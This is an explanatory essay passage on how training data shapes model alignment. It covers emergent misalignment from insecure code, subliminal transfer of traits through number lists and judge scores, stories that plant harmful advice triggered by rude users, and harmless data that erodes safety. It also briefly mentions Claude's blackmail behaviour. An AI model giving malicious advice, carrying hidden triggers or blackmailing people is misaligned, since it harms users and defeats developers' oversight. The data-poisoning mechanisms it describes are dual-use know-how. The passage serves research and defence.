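Reading the decisive examples doesn't always reveal what they teach a model, as it would have in the cases so far. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6%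 on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

When the fine-tuning examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. A filter for bad code would treat both datasets alike, even though the course examples imply an author who is helping students rather than hiding security holes from a customer.

One explanation is that models learn in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code may then make a model more likely to act like a malicious character in general, not just when writing code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model by looking for a small set of directions in its internal signals that corresponded to such a character. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the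 rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

The study also found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased the broad misalignment. Variety seems to make the character the model learns more general, though a curator might expect it to reduce the examples' effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's earlier training matters. The model's internal signals on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But the explanation is still in dispute, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). That paper also warns that measured misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate can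 fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

The spread does follow a pattern, which could help developers. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The relationship was close to

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

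Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. A medical rate of 84% would mean a repair rate of 31%, and 98% would mean about 50%.

Changing the speed or length of training mostly moved models along the same line relating how well they learned the original lesson to how far the harm spread, so the harm spread less only when the model learned less of the lesson. Training only the last few layers made the line flatter, so the harm spread less even in models that had learned the lesson well. The data was the same, so the training method changed how far a fault in the data spread. The line's predictions were less reliable for a model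 that the team had left out when fitting it.

Good behaviour can generalise too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A careful reader can see that something is wrong with insecure code, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which a reader would see nothing wrong with the training data. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning.

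Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). One theory is that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal signals in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it chooses. A student with the same starting weights can most easily match those numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it comes to like cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this theory by showing that removing the direction from the teacher's signals while it wrote the numbers prevented the student from acquiring the trait.

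Subliminal learning may be less of a danger to ordinary training than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

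Subliminal learning also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, when it had the same standing instructions as during fine-tuning, but only 12.9% of the time without them. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on a trait. But they mostly used two small open models, and they could not check what kind of fine-tuning OpenAI used for the models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably.

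A trait can also pass from one model to another without the second model training on the first one's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored a student model's outputs, and the student trained only on those outputs. The preference could reach the student through the scores alone. This didn't happen in tests where the judge and student had different base models, so using an unrelated judge may reduce the risk.

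Filters are of little use against this kind of transfer. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes synthetic records of AI agents at work, written by a model instructed to include harmful actions. Removing those actions did not remove the misalignment that the records caused. The researchers suspect, but did not prove, that the tendency was spread throughout the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing defences require a developer to know which trait to look for.

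Recording which model wrote each synthetic document would be more useful here than reading the documents. A developer could then avoid training a model on text from a related model with known faults.

### Harmless examples that add up

Human-sounding text can have a similar effect without any hidden code. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning on short stories about people who help others. In one experiment, the helper in 100 of the 6,000 stories responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one, so a developer who tested it only with polite users would have missed the problem.

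A filter might catch those 100 stories. It would have more trouble with the stories in a second experiment, in which the helpers always gave good advice and only their body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets. The researchers removed every story that stated the dislike openly. After they fine-tuned the assistant on the rest, it became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The preference came from a tendency shared by 4,000 stories, none of which would justify removal on its own, because a character's fingers pausing over a keyboard is an ordinary detail.

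The assistant adopted more habits from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones. It also adopted more from characters tied to prestigious universities like Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters tied to less prestigious ones. So the influence of each kind of character doesn't depend only on how many stories are about them.

Ordinary examples can also weaken safety gradually. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, although it can still recognise them as harmful. Suppose each of 10,000 helpful answers pushes a model 0.01 units towards complying with harmful requests, and a filter removes any answer that pushes it by more than 1 unit. The filter would remove none of the answers, although together they push the model by 100 units.

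A developer can look for such effects by examining a dataset as a whole. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict if fine-tuning on a dataset would produce a particular fault. Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher risk to a case that went wrong than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Leading models that looked at 100 examples scored between 48% and 65%.

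The team did better by having a model search the whole dataset for patterns, rate how strongly and broadly each one pushed towards misbehaviour, and combine the ratings with how common each pattern was. This method scored 80% and found harmful examples that a standard filter missed. When the team removed the flagged examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests but showed no clear improvement in open conversation. Developers can use the method to decide which datasets need a closer look, but it is not good enough to certify a dataset as safe.

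### Coverage problems and alignment problems

An alignment problem can also be a coverage problem, caused by missing data. In CoinRun, the agent had the wrong goal because its training data lacked levels with the coin in other places. Claude's blackmail also seems to have come largely from a gap in its safety training.

A wrong goal can be harder to detect than a lack of data. A model trained on too little Swahili writes bad Swahili, and a speaker will notice. But a model with the wrong goal may perform perfectly on everything in its training data and look just as competent when it fails. More testing of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the tests have the same gap as the data.

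The two problems also require different amounts of data. Learning a language takes a huge number of examples because there is so much to learn. The CoinRun agent could already reach any part of a level, so it needed only enough examples to show which part mattered. For this kind of problem, each group's share of the data matters less than whether any examples distinguish the intended goal from the likely alternatives.

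Alignment failures are most clearly distinct from data problems when nobody can supply the training examples needed to correct them. Developers can't collect data from next year, and a model may recognise an artificial test however carefully they build it. In other cases, developers can create the situation but can't tell which answer is right. For example, a persuasive report on a difficult subject might be wrong, and adding it to the training data with a good rating would reward persuasiveness regardless of accuracy. Developers then need other methods, such as examining the model's internal signals or limiting what it can do without permission.

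Even when developers can supply the examples, they need to keep some kinds of situation out of training and use them only for tests. Otherwise they may get another result like Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, which was little evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.
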